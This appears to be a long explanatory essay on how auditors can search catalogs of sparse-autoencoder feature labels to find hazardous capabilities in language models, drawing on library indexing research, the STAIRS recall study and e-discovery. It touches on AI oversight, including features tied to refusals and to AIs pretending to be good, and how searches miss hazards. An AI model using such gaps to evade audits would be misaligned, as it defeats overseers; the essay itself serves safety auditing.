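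A more encouraging result comes from HIVE, a system that suggests terms from several controlled vocabularies. *The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012) describes a test in which 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals described scientific records first in their own keywords, then with terms chosen from HIVE's suggestions. *HIVEing* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2014) gives the full results, in which consistency rose by 22 percent on Rolling's measure and 25 percent on Hooper's. But the test introduced a controlled vocabulary and suggested terms at the same time, so participants may have agreed because they accepted the same suggestions, whether or not the vocabulary was any good. They also had trouble with words that have several meanings, which would matter for a term like "virus".

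In *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011) tested how much structure a vocabulary needs. Sixty-three people each indexed three abstracts using one of three tools built from the same terms. Consistency between indexers was 39.5% with a plain list with synonym references, 27.7% with a standard thesaurus, which adds broader terms, and 29.8% with a thesaurus that has a scope note for every term. The professionals among them reached 55.7% with the plain list and only 23.7% with the scope notes, but there were just three professionals per tool, so those two figures could easily be due to chance. None of the participants had used these vocabularies before.

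The safest reading is that synonym references are worth maintaining, but the rest of a thesaurus may not be. Language models could change this, though none of these studies tested it. A pipeline can show the labeler the whole scope note every time, whereas a busy indexer may skip it.

A thesaurus can at least make disagreement easier to measure. Medelyan and Witten, in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, propose comparing indexers in a way that accounts for relations between terms. Two labelers who chose "attacks on power grids" and "attacks on industrial control systems" would then be rated more consistent than two who chose unrelated terms. This works only if the labelers share a thesaurus. Cleverdon estimates that if two competent people each write a thesaurus on the same subject, they may have only 60% of their terms in common. If every AI developer wrote its own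 list of hazards, their catalogs would be hard to compare.

### An existing catalog of safety features

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to a hazard taxonomy for features. It groups 1,758 safety-related features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, under four fixed headings: pornography, politics, violence and terror. The labels under each heading are free text.

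Weng and colleagues started from the concepts and looked for features to match. They collected user queries about each concept and had a language model rewrite every query to remove the concept but keep the other wording, which gave them 10,000 pairs. They labeled a feature only if it met thresholds for both recall, the share of queries about the concept that it fired on, and precision, the share of its firings that were on those queries rather than the rewritten ones. For example, a feature that fires on 60 of 100 queries about a kind of violence, and on 5 of the rewritten versions, has 60% recall and about 92% precision.

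The rewritten queries are near misses, so this filter works well for removing features that respond to something broader than the hazard. It may also remove narrower features. For example, a feature for one unusual method of attack might fire on only one query in 100 and fail the recall threshold, unless the researchers had given that method its own category.

The labels are of moderate quality. With DeepSeek-R1, the best of three labeling models, the average simulation score was 0.33, and about 80% of labels scored above 0.2, the level at which Weng and colleagues consider a feature's behavior interpretable. The number of features under the headings depended heavily on the SAE's settings. In one layer, an SAE with 200 active features per token yielded 1,160 safety features, while one with 2,000 yielded none. An empty heading may therefore result from the SAE's settings rather than from anything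 about the model.

The four headings suit a company that moderates content. None is for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so an auditor concerned with severe harm would need a different list.

### Hazards and concepts that nobody has named

That gap illustrates the main objection to a controlled vocabulary, which is that it covers only hazards someone has foreseen. Libraries have the same problem. King and colleagues point out that a document can become important for a passage that seemed minor when the indexer read it. The index terms then won't lead anyone to that passage, though a search of the text still could.

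The objection has less force for feature catalogs because they are much easier to re-index. A library would have to pay people to reread its collection, whereas the owner of a feature catalog can add a term and run the labeling model again. The vocabulary then lags behind the discovery of a new hazard by days instead of decades, though it still lacks terms for hazards nobody has thought of.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a model's concepts badly. Researchers who find a "sentiment neuron", for example, may assume from the familiar name that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A fixed list of labels makes this worse, because the labeler has to choose the nearest permitted term even when it is a poor match.

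One proposed remedy is to coin new words for machine concepts. The proposal cites earlier work in which researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts. In a catalog, a coined term could stand for a set of example texts until someone works out a better definition.

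If this is right, it counts against free labels too, because labelers also write those in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description might capture any concept, but consider such descriptions too clumsy for everyday communication. That matters less in a catalog, where an entry has room for a paragraph. The hazards are also defined in human terms. An auditor wants to know whether the model can help someone make a weapon, however it represents the steps. But a feature important to that ability may have a label nobody would connect with weapons, and neither free labels nor a controlled vocabulary solves that problem.

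A catalog entry can hold a free label, several controlled terms and the example texts, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between free text and a controlled vocabulary. King and colleagues tried this combination in a small test of 20 searches. Adding thesaurus terms to searchable titles and abstracts didn't change recall but raised the average number of documents returned from 17 to 22. Auditors shouldn't expect controlled terms to find much that a good free-text search would miss.

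The better reason to include terms from a shared list of hazards is that an auditor can then compare how many features each labeler assigned to each hazard. The auditor can also see which hazards have no features assigned to them, which free labels don't show. If no feature has the term "attacks on water systems", the auditor can run texts about such attacks through the model to find out which features fire.

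Labelers also need a way to flag possible hazards that the vocabulary doesn't cover. A general "unclassified" label would collect far too many features to read, because most features respond to harmless things such as punctuation or baseball and fit no hazard term. It would work better to ask labelers whether a feature responds to something that could cause severe harm and that no term covers. If they answer yes for only 100 or so features in a million, an auditor can check them all and add new terms for any real hazards.

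## Matching an auditor's words to the labels

An auditor who searches for "germ warfare" may miss a feature labeled "biological weapons", because people often use different names for the same thing. A thesaurus can redirect some of these searches, but only from words its makers thought of.

### How often two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1983), in *Statistical Semantics*, measured how often people choose the same name for a thing. They worked at Bell Laboratories and wanted to know how well untrained people could use computer systems that respond to keywords. They set four tasks:

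- 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for 25 kinds of correction to a typed text.
- 337 university students described 50 common objects so that another person or a computer could guess them.
- 30 homemakers named the categories that items on a list of goods for sale belonged to.
- 24 cooks, from novices to cooking teachers, chose keywords for 188 recipes.

The researchers kept one main word or short phrase from each answer and ignored word endings. If a share $p_i$ of people use word $i$ for an object, the chance that two random people use the same word is

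$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose 30% of people call a correction "omit", 20% call it "delete", and 50 other words get 1% each. The chance of a match is then 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.005, or 13.5%. The real results were similar:

| Task | Two people choose the same word | Best single name | Best three names | Every word known, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corrections | 11% | 19–22% | 42–49% | 40–53% |
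| Common objects | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% | 58–88% |
| Goods for sale | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% | 47–96% |
| Recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% | 26–46% |

The last three columns show how often a search would succeed if a designer chose names based on people's answers. The researchers got the lower figures by choosing names from half of the answers and testing them on the other half, and the higher figures by using the same answers for choosing and testing.

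The follow-up, *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), covered five domains. In each domain, two people chose the same word for an object less than 20% of the time. If one designer picks a favorite word for each object, 80% to 90% of searches will fail in many common situations.

Picking a better word helps only to a limited extent. The square of the most popular word's share is one term in the sum above, so it can't be larger than the sum. If two people agree 15% of the time, even the best word matches at most $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of searches. Expertise didn't improve agreement. Pairs of expert cooks choosing keywords for other experts agreed 11% of the time, while pairs of novices choosing for novices agreed 32% of the time. Each group had only a few cooks, but the result gives no reason to expect that a virologist's labels would be easier to find than anyone else's.

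### Giving each feature many names

As a remedy, Furnas and colleagues propose storing many names, or aliases, for each object. For the common objects, even 15 names each would have missed 20% to 40% of the words people used. The best version, unlimited aliasing, keeps every word anyone has tried, records what they meant by it, and offers the most likely matches. The table's last column estimates how well this works when the system can offer three guesses. The recipes did worst because many of them share the same words, so three guesses often weren't enough. This is less of a problem in a catalog, where an auditor can read far more than three results. In the introduction to the 1987 paper, which Durusau quotes on a blog about semantic diversity, Furnas and colleagues write that rich lists of aliases can improve success rates by a factor of three to five.

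The 80% to 90% failure rate doesn't apply directly to feature catalogs, because labels have several words and auditors can search with phrases. But the extra words in a label usually narrow its meaning instead of adding synonyms. For example, the label "attacks on power plants" doesn't include another name for a power plant.

A language model could write 20 aliases for each of a million features for about $4,000, even if each alias cost as much as a full label. But all 20 aliases for a feature would depend on the same reading of it, so a labeler that mistook a weapons feature for ordinary chemistry would write 20 names for ordinary chemistry. Unlimited aliasing is harder to copy because it needs a record of past searches, and few people will have searched for a rare hazard.

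Aliases would also help with duplicate labels. When Furnas and colleagues required every recipe to have a unique name, the success rate for the best names they could find fell from 31% to 11%, because many recipes could not be given their most popular word. Making every feature label unique could likewise make features harder to find. A catalog can avoid this by giving each feature one unique label and several aliases that other features may share.

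### What search software can fix

The simplest tool is a keyword search, which returns labels that contain the auditor's words. Good software also matches different forms of a word, such as "virus" and "viruses", which the figures in the table already take into account. Keyword search is fully subject to the vocabulary problem, and it also returns unwanted meanings. A search for "virus" finds features about computer viruses as well as diseases.

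People understand each other much better than these figures suggest. In a second experiment, 25 people read the students' full descriptions of the common objects, which averaged about eight words, and guessed the right object about 80% of the time. The difficulty comes mainly from matching single words literally, and newer search tools can compare whole phrases by meaning.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool that matches a user's query to the labels of SAE features. It uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool embeds the query and every label, then ranks the labels by cosine similarity to the query. "Germ warfare" and "biological weapons" should score as close even though they share no words, so embeddings remove much of the synonym problem.

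Label searches can't recover anything that the labels leave out. In one example, a ConceptViz user searched for "plant" and found a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature also fired strongly on a text in which "plant" meant a factory. A search for "factories" would probably rank this feature low, because its label doesn't mention that meaning. ConceptViz can reveal such gaps by plotting how strongly each example text activates a feature against how similar the text is to the label. The factory text stood out because it had high activation and low similarity. But users see this plot only after opening the feature, and someone searching for factories would have no reason to open one labeled as being about plants.

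*Query expansion* adds other wordings to the search. ConceptViz uses GPT-4o to suggest a better query, and for "plant" it suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". This worked well for a user interested in botany, but it would mislead an auditor interested in power plants. Searching with several wordings is safer than replacing the original. It is also closely related to aliasing, because, as Furnas and colleagues point out, trying three words against one stored name is mathematically the same as trying one word against three stored names. A query expander can cover different names for a hazard, but it can't predict that the labeler called it "laboratory procedures".

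In *reranking*, a language model reads the query alongside each of the top labels and reorders them by how well they match. The model can distinguish preventing the spread of a virus from increasing it, even when an embedding doesn't. But it can only reorder the labels it receives. If the embedding search passes on 100 labels and the right one is in 900th place, reranking won't help.

An auditor could avoid that cutoff by having a language model read every label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar system, which uses a language model to pick the feature descriptions that match a doctor's query and then retrieves images with those features. With a million labels of about 15 tokens each, the model would read about 15 million tokens per query, which would cost a few dollars at the per-token price implied by the $200 labeling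 cost. Reading every label would be too slow for a public website but reasonable for an audit. It would still miss any hazard that the labels don't describe.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is only as reliable as the SAEs and automated labels it uses. They tested it with 12 computer science students, who spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a topic of their choice. The students gave the query tool an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. The study reported ratings and comments, but not how many relevant features the students missed. An auditor can't infer recall from the ratings, because people may be satisfied with a search that missed something important.

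### Searching with examples

Searching with a passage, as Neuronpedia allows, spares the auditor from choosing words for a query. It was also the main search method that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features responded to:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. phrases containing "Golden Gate"
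4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Labels still matter in this kind of search. Templeton and colleagues found that automated labels made all their search methods much more effective, because a label shows at a glance what a feature represents. A long passage can activate thousands of features, so an auditor will read the labels to decide which ones to open. If the important feature is labeled "laboratory procedures", the auditor may skip it even though the search found it.

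The features that fire most strongly on a passage often respond to its punctuation, grammar or some incidental detail. Templeton and colleagues filtered these out by using several prompts about the same subject and keeping only the features that fired on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which were similar but lacked the concept, and removed the features that fired on those. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as those about AIs pretending to be good. To find one feature for insecure code, they instead trained a simple classifier to separate secure from vulnerable code using the features' activations, then looked at which features it relied on.

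*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) automates this kind of search for an image generator. The method starts with pictures in which a concept, such as horses, is outlined. It scores each feature by its share of the total activation inside those outlines, minus its share inside the outlines of other objects. If a feature accounts for 4% of the activation on horses and 0.1% on other objects, it scores 0.039. A feature for sharp edges scores zero if it accounts for 5% on each. Starting from the top of the ranking, the method looks for the smallest set of up to 64 features that lets a classifier tell horse from background nearly as well as with every feature.

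This method is a good template for an audit because it returns a set of features, and a hazard may be spread over several. It also shows how much of the relevant information the set contains. Baker reports that the chosen features worked well for adding objects to images and removing them. But the tests covered only 20 kinds of common object, which are much easier to illustrate and outline than a dangerous skill.

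Filtering by activation can also miss features that matter to the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which should end in "Sacramento". Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California were among those that helped most with the answer. But they ranked 70th and 97th by how strongly they fired, so an auditor who read the top 50 would have missed both.

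*Attribution* ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's next word instead. For feature $i$, with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the estimate is

$$A_i = f_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a word, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how the gap between the two scores changes as the activations $x$ change. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effect when the researchers switched them off, compared with only three of the ten most strongly active features. Templeton and colleagues call this a somewhat cherry-picked example, and for some other prompts the method found nothing interesting. The method also needs particular words to compare, so it suits a short factual answer better than a long set of instructions. Still, the researchers found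 it useful for identifying the features behind Claude's refusals of harmful requests.

An auditor who has already found one relevant feature can also look for others with similar directions. This requires no new prompt.

The main limitation of searching with examples is that the auditor must already know a prompt that triggers the hazard's features. A language model can write example passages, but the auditor has to name the hazard first, and the model may refuse if the subject is a weapon. An auditor who reads through the labels about dangerous chemicals may come across a technique they had never heard of. An audit should therefore search the labels as well, even if examples find more of the known hazards.

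### Finding texts through features

The strongest evidence that searches of feature labels can work comes from experiments with a slightly different goal. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to find texts with a given property, such as a hedging tone. They used a dictionary of 65,536 features that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Their method has three steps:

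1. An embedding model finds the features whose labels are closest to the query.
2. Optionally, a language model reranks them by relevance.
3. The system scores each text by a weighted sum of how strongly it activates those features, and returns the texts with the highest scores.

They tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts each: chatbot prompts, chatbot responses, reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, general documents, biology abstracts and short stories. Each collection had 30 to 50 queries, and a language model judged which texts were relevant. The competing methods included keyword search and ordinary text embeddings, some with query expansion.

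The main measure was mean average precision, which is higher when a method ranks relevant texts near the top. If a query has two relevant texts and a method ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so the average precision is 0.75. The final score is the mean over all queries.

The feature-based method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining it with the best alternative worked better than either alone. It did best on chatbot responses, reasoning traces and general documents. Skipping the reranking step made the results slightly worse. New labels written from two large text collections improved the results on similar texts, which suggests that the original labels had limited the search.

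In one example, the query was "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed the problem, while the feature-based method returned a text that repeated the same French phrase over and over. This is encouraging for audits, where what a model does matters more than what a text is about. But the query used nearly the same words as a feature label already in the catalog, "model is stuck in repetitive output loop".

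These experiments measure whether the system finds the right texts, not whether an auditor finds a particular feature. If five features respond to hedging, the search might miss three of them and still return good texts. An auditor might need one of those three, because it could be the only one that fires on a dangerous variant.

A separate test by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to checking the labels. They compared collections of texts with a known difference, such as film genre or tone, and found which features differed most in how often they fired. GPT-5 scored how well the top five labels matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some labels were quite indirect. For texts with an "organized" tone, one top feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content",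 which few people would find by searching for "organized".

The dictionary also had labels for only 61,521 of its features, leaving about 4,000 unlabeled. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. If so, a search of these labels would be least reliable for the subjects an auditor cares about. An auditor should check for missing entries before searching any published catalog.

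### A search for one hazard

Suppose an auditor is looking for features related to cyberattacks on the power grid. In this invented example, the catalog has a million features, and six of them are relevant:

| What the feature fires on | Its label |
|---|---|
| Attacks on power stations | Hacking of power stations |
| Sabotage of electrical substations | Tampering with substations |
| Attacks on industrial controllers | Computer security |
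| Commands that switch equipment on and off | Industrial automation |
| Theft of engineers' passwords | None |
| False readings on control room screens | Numbers in tables |

The auditor starts with a keyword search for "power" or "grid". The search returns "hacking of power stations", along with labels about powers of attorney and grid layouts for websites. An embedding search for "cyberattacks on the power grid" adds "tampering with substations". "Computer security" is also related to the query, but hundreds of features have that label or a similar one, so it isn't in the top 100 results.

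Next, a language model expands the query with phrases like "sabotage of industrial control systems", which adds "industrial automation" to the results. The auditor then asks the model to rerank the results and keep only those about attacks. This removes the websites and powers of attorney, but also "industrial automation", because that label sounds harmless.

The auditor next searches by example, using ten passages about attacks on power stations, all involving stolen passwords and industrial controllers, and ten about routine maintenance as negative prompts. Only the "computer security" feature and the unlabeled one fire on all of the attack passages and none of the maintenance passages. The search misses the substation feature because none of the passages mention substations. It again excludes "industrial automation", which also fires on the maintenance passages. Attribution identifies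 it, however, because the feature strongly affects which command the model writes next.

Together, these searches find five of the six features, but no single search finds more than three. The sixth feature fires on false readings, which attackers might use to hide their actions from the operators. The searches miss it because its label, "numbers in tables", does not suggest the power grid, and none of the passages described this tactic. A power engineer might have thought to include a passage that did. The feature would then have fired, but the auditor would still have had to look past its label.

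## Why searchers overestimate what they have found

The auditor in the power grid example has found five good features and cannot know that there is a sixth. Most people in that position would probably assume they had found nearly everything, and they could be badly wrong. The best-known evidence for this comes from a test of a document search system called STAIRS, in which two lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the documents they needed but had found about 20%.

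### The STAIRS test

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM product that searched the text of documents for words and combinations of words. They tested it on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company was using to defend itself in a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as a $237 million dispute over the building of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system.

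The two lawyers who led the defense wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew the case and the software, turned each request into queries and sent copies of what they found to the lawyer who made it. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as necessary. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

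Blair and Maron measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. They calculated precision from the lawyers' grades, but to estimate recall they had to look for relevant documents that the searches had missed. Most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or at most 0.5% of the collection, and a random sample of the whole collection found none of the missing ones. The researchers therefore sampled from groups of documents that were likely to contain some. If a successful query required four terms, for example, they looked at documents that had three of the terms but not the fourth. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The estimates leave out relevant documents outside the sampled groups, so the recall figures are upper limits.

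Precision averaged 79.0% and recall averaged 20.0%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% that the lawyers believed they had reached in all of them. In the nine searches that returned only relevant documents, recall averaged less than 10%.

### Words that nobody predicted

Many of the misses were due to wording. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident. Critics called it an "accident", but those involved tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Some relevant documents described only the technical causes and mentioned neither the accident nor the people in it.

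Another search was for documents about "trap correction". Blair and Maron found that some documents used the name "wire warp" instead, and others used "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and all the documents about its tests in another city used "air truck". After more than 40 hours of searching, Blair and Maron ran out of time before they had found all the names.

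A search for "gauge" also missed documents with the misspelling "guage", and a search for "steel quantity" missed documents that only gave the number of girders and beams. STAIRS had a thesaurus that had taken an engineer 18 months to build, but Blair reports that it didn't find any relevant documents that ordinary searches had missed. It linked engineering terms, while the lawyers needed it to link the different ways people talked about the legal issues.

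The size of the collection made this worse. A single word could return more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required several words at once. Let $s_i$ be the chance that a searcher thinks of word $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that a relevant document contains it. If all of these chances are independent, a query that requires $n$ words finds a given relevant document with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i d_i$$

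In an example from Blair and Maron, a one-word query has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of finding the document. Adding a second word, with chances of 0.5 and 0.6, lowers that to 12.6%. A five-word query has a 2.8% chance if all ten factors are 0.7. The lawyers' total recall was higher because their searches combined many queries.

Searching labels with embeddings avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need every word to match. It would probably connect "accident" with "incident", but it has little chance of connecting "trap correction" with "Roman circle method".

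### Why the lawyers didn't notice

The lawyers could see that about four in five of the documents they received were relevant, but not how many relevant documents they had missed. Don Swanson had called this error the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. A large collection has something useful on almost any subject, and finding it gives searchers the impression that they have missed little.

The lawyers tried to judge what was missing, but they judged it badly. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, tested whether they had simply mistaken precision for recall and found that this didn't fit their behavior. They sometimes asked for more searching when precision was already as high as 100%, and they accepted some later results after precision had fallen sharply.

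The same two lawyers and two paralegals were also unusually well placed to judge how much they had found, because they had chosen the documents for the collection over the course of a year and had seen all of them before. They recognized relevant documents very consistently, but they remembered only the gist of the documents, not their exact words or how many there were. Sometimes they recalled more than the search had found and kept looking, yet they still finished each search convinced that they had reached their 75% target. An auditor has never read most of a feature catalog, so has even less to compare the results with.

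Having the lawyers run the searches themselves didn't clearly help. On five requests, their recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

People searching for documents have also overestimated how much they found. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly in which most participants thought they had found about 51% to 60% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 7%.

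### The dispute over the result

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, argued that STAIRS had done about as well as anyone should expect. Blair and Maron had concluded that full-text search was worse than human indexing, but they hadn't tested a human-indexed system. Salton compared their result with an earlier test of Medlars, a medical database with human indexing and more than 700,000 documents:

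| Medlars searches | Recall | Precision | Documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| Average | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| Broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |

The STAIRS result is almost identical to the first row. Salton argued that the lawyers had searched too narrowly and could have found far more by broadening their queries and reading more irrelevant documents. He also pointed to a NASA test on 44,000 documents, about the size of the STAIRS collection, in which searches of titles and abstracts reached 78% recall and searches of human-assigned terms reached 56%.

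Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in 1990, and Blair returned to the subject in 1996 with a more general argument about why recall figures from different tests are hard to compare. A recall estimate depends on five uncertain things:

1. what the searcher counts as relevant, and how consistently
2. when the searcher stops
3. where the evaluator looks for missed documents
4. what the evaluator counts as relevant
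5. when the evaluator stops

Blair considers the third and fifth the most important. Because of them, an evaluator who makes less effort to find missed documents finds fewer and so reports higher recall for the same search. Swanson had made a similar criticism of the Medlars and Cranfield tests, and estimated that the second Cranfield test may have missed about 90% of the relevant documents, which would make its recall figures much too high.

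Incentives can make this overestimation worse. IBM claimed its internal studies showed recall of 80% to 90% for STAIRS. Blair warns that researchers who test their own employer's product may be under pressure to produce good results. An AI developer's staff would be in the same position if they measured the recall of the company's feature catalog.

Salton was right that the STAIRS test couldn't show that human indexing is better. But the dispute doesn't affect the gap between what the lawyers found and what they thought they had found. If Blair and Maron overlooked relevant documents, the gap was even larger than they reported. Broadening a search is good advice, but a searcher who believes recall is already above 75% has no reason to follow it.

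Auditors should follow it anyway, because doing so would take little time. If a hazard has ten features, a search with 89% recall and 20% precision would return about 45 features, including nine of the ten. Checking them all at half an hour each would take less than three working days.

### What later legal searches achieved

Later legal searches did much better than 20%. Baron, the director of litigation at the US National Archives, came across the STAIRS study after a huge search of White House e-mail, and then helped start the Legal Track, a yearly test of search methods for lawsuits (Baron, 2007). The track began in 2006 as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs.

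Better software didn't immediately improve recall. Tomlinson (2008) analyzed several methods that the software company Open Text had entered in the 2007 test. When each method returned the same number of documents, none had higher estimated recall, on average, than the keyword query that the two sides in the mock lawsuit had negotiated.

The big improvement came from methods that learn from the searcher's judgments. Grossman and Cormack examined five searches from the 2009 test, which used 836,165 Enron e-mails and attachments. A team from the University of Waterloo, which included Cormack, did four of them. The team first searched by hand and marked about 12,500 documents as relevant or not. A learning program used these judgments to estimate how likely every other document was to be relevant. The team then read the documents rated most likely to be relevant, and their new judgments improved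 the program's estimates. The company H5 did the fifth search by writing many very precise queries and refining them against samples.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted searches | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| People reading every document | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The second row is an estimate based on samples of the collection that law students and professional reviewers read. The difference in precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall isn't statistically significant. On average, the computer-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection.

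Grossman and Cormack picked these two teams out of eleven because they expected them to do well, so the results show what good teams can do rather than what a typical search achieves. The answer key may also overstate how well both methods did. It treated the reviewers' judgments as correct unless a team appealed, so a relevant document that everyone had missed would usually count as irrelevant.

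Even reviewers who read every document missed many relevant ones, and on one topic they found only about a quarter. Of 211 documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected on two other topics, Grossman and Cormack judged 65% to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be debatable. One reviewer, looking for messages about destroying documents, rejected an e-mail whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. An auditor who has a person or a language model read every label in a catalog should expect some misses of this kind.

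The learning methods have since become easier to use. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that can start from a short query or a single relevant document. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) discusses a 2016 TREC test in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71 at the point where recall and precision are equal, while two methods with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51.

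An auditor could use the same approach on a feature catalog by marking features as relevant or not and letting a program suggest similar ones. It might not work as well, because a rare hazard may have only a handful of features, and each can take half an hour to check. The Enron searches each returned between 2,154 and 23,252 documents, which gave the program many examples to learn from, and the Waterloo team judged most documents in about three seconds.

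### When one feature is enough

Even 20% recall might be good enough for an audit. A lawyer may need nearly every relevant document, but an auditor may need only one feature per hazard, because one is enough to prompt a proper test of the model. If a hazard has ten features and a search has a 20% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Recall is 20% per feature but 89% per hazard. The STAIRS test partly supports this argument. According to Blair, every completed search found some relevant documents, so the lawyers would have succeeded every time if they had needed only one document per request.

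They did less well if the one document had to be important. For 13 of the requests, neither the searches nor the samples turned up any document that the lawyers graded as vital. Blair left those requests out and got an average recall of 48.2% for vital documents. If we assume that every request had at least one vital document and count those 13 as zero, the average falls to 32.6%. Auditors face the same choice with hazards for which nobody has found a feature. Leaving those hazards out of the average makes the catalog look better, even though they are the cases that matter most.

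The 89% figure also depends on the misses being independent, and in the STAIRS collection they clearly weren't. Every document about the tests in the other city used the name "air truck", so a lawyer who knew only the name "trap correction" could have missed all of them, however many there were.

Feature catalogs are likely to have the same problem, because one language model usually writes all the labels. If it gives the label "laboratory procedures" to one feature for making a virus more contagious, it will probably do the same with similar features. A search can also miss all of a hazard's features at once if the publisher has removed harmful entries or the auditor doesn't know the usual name for a technique.

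Suppose the labeler describes a quarter of hazards well, and a search has a 65% chance of finding each of their features. It describes the rest badly, and the chance for each of their features is only 5%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of finding at least one feature for a hazard is lower:

| Features per hazard | If all misses are independent | If labels are good for some hazards and bad for others |
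|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 84% |

With ten features per hazard, the search now misses 45% of hazards completely instead of 11%. If a hazard's features were always found or missed together, the chance of finding any of them would stay at 20% however many there were. A second search therefore helps most when it works differently from the first, as a search with example passages does.

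Common topics may have dozens of features, but a rare technique may have only one, in which case recall per hazard is no better than recall per feature. The hazards that people write about most are therefore likely to be the easiest to find.

This makes it easy for an auditor to fall for the fallacy of abundance. Suppose the auditor searches for 20 dangerous capabilities and quickly finds convincing features for 18 of them. The catalog seems excellent, so the auditor concludes that the model probably lacks the other two. But the features for those two may be rare or badly labeled, and the 18 successes are no evidence that the search would have found them. The lawyers were satisfied with all 40 of their searches, including one that found less than 3% of the relevant documents.

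## From a matching feature to a claim about capability

An auditor can also read too much into a match. Suppose a search finds a feature accurately labeled "making a virus more contagious". The feature may only help the model recognize the subject, as a spam filter can detect scams without being able to write them. It may help the model refuse requests about the subject. It may carry general knowledge that the model uses to summarize a newspaper article about virus research. Or it may be part of an ability to help someone make a virus more contagious. The feature could fire on much the same texts in all four cases, so a labeler would probably give it the same label.

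A feature that matches a hazard may well be one the model uses to refuse. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025) found that about 5% of the neurons in several language models were responsible for their safe behavior. A model has to detect dangerous requests to refuse them, so safety training may give it more features for a hazard while making it less likely to help.

A match may therefore prove very little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can give effective help with a biological weapon. The training text of nearly every large model discusses such weapons, so suppose that 95% of models with the capability have a matching feature, and 90% of models without it have one too. After finding a match, the auditor should put the chance at

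$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.105$$

or 10.5%. A narrower feature could prove more, but only if models without the capability rarely have it.

Templeton and colleagues found safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against inferring much from them. They weren't surprised that such features exist, since people already knew that models can produce harmful output if their safety training is inadequate or a user gets around it. But they considered the features' existence a good reason to study when they fire. They wrote that the features might plausibly be useful for safety, but that they had not shown that any of them are.

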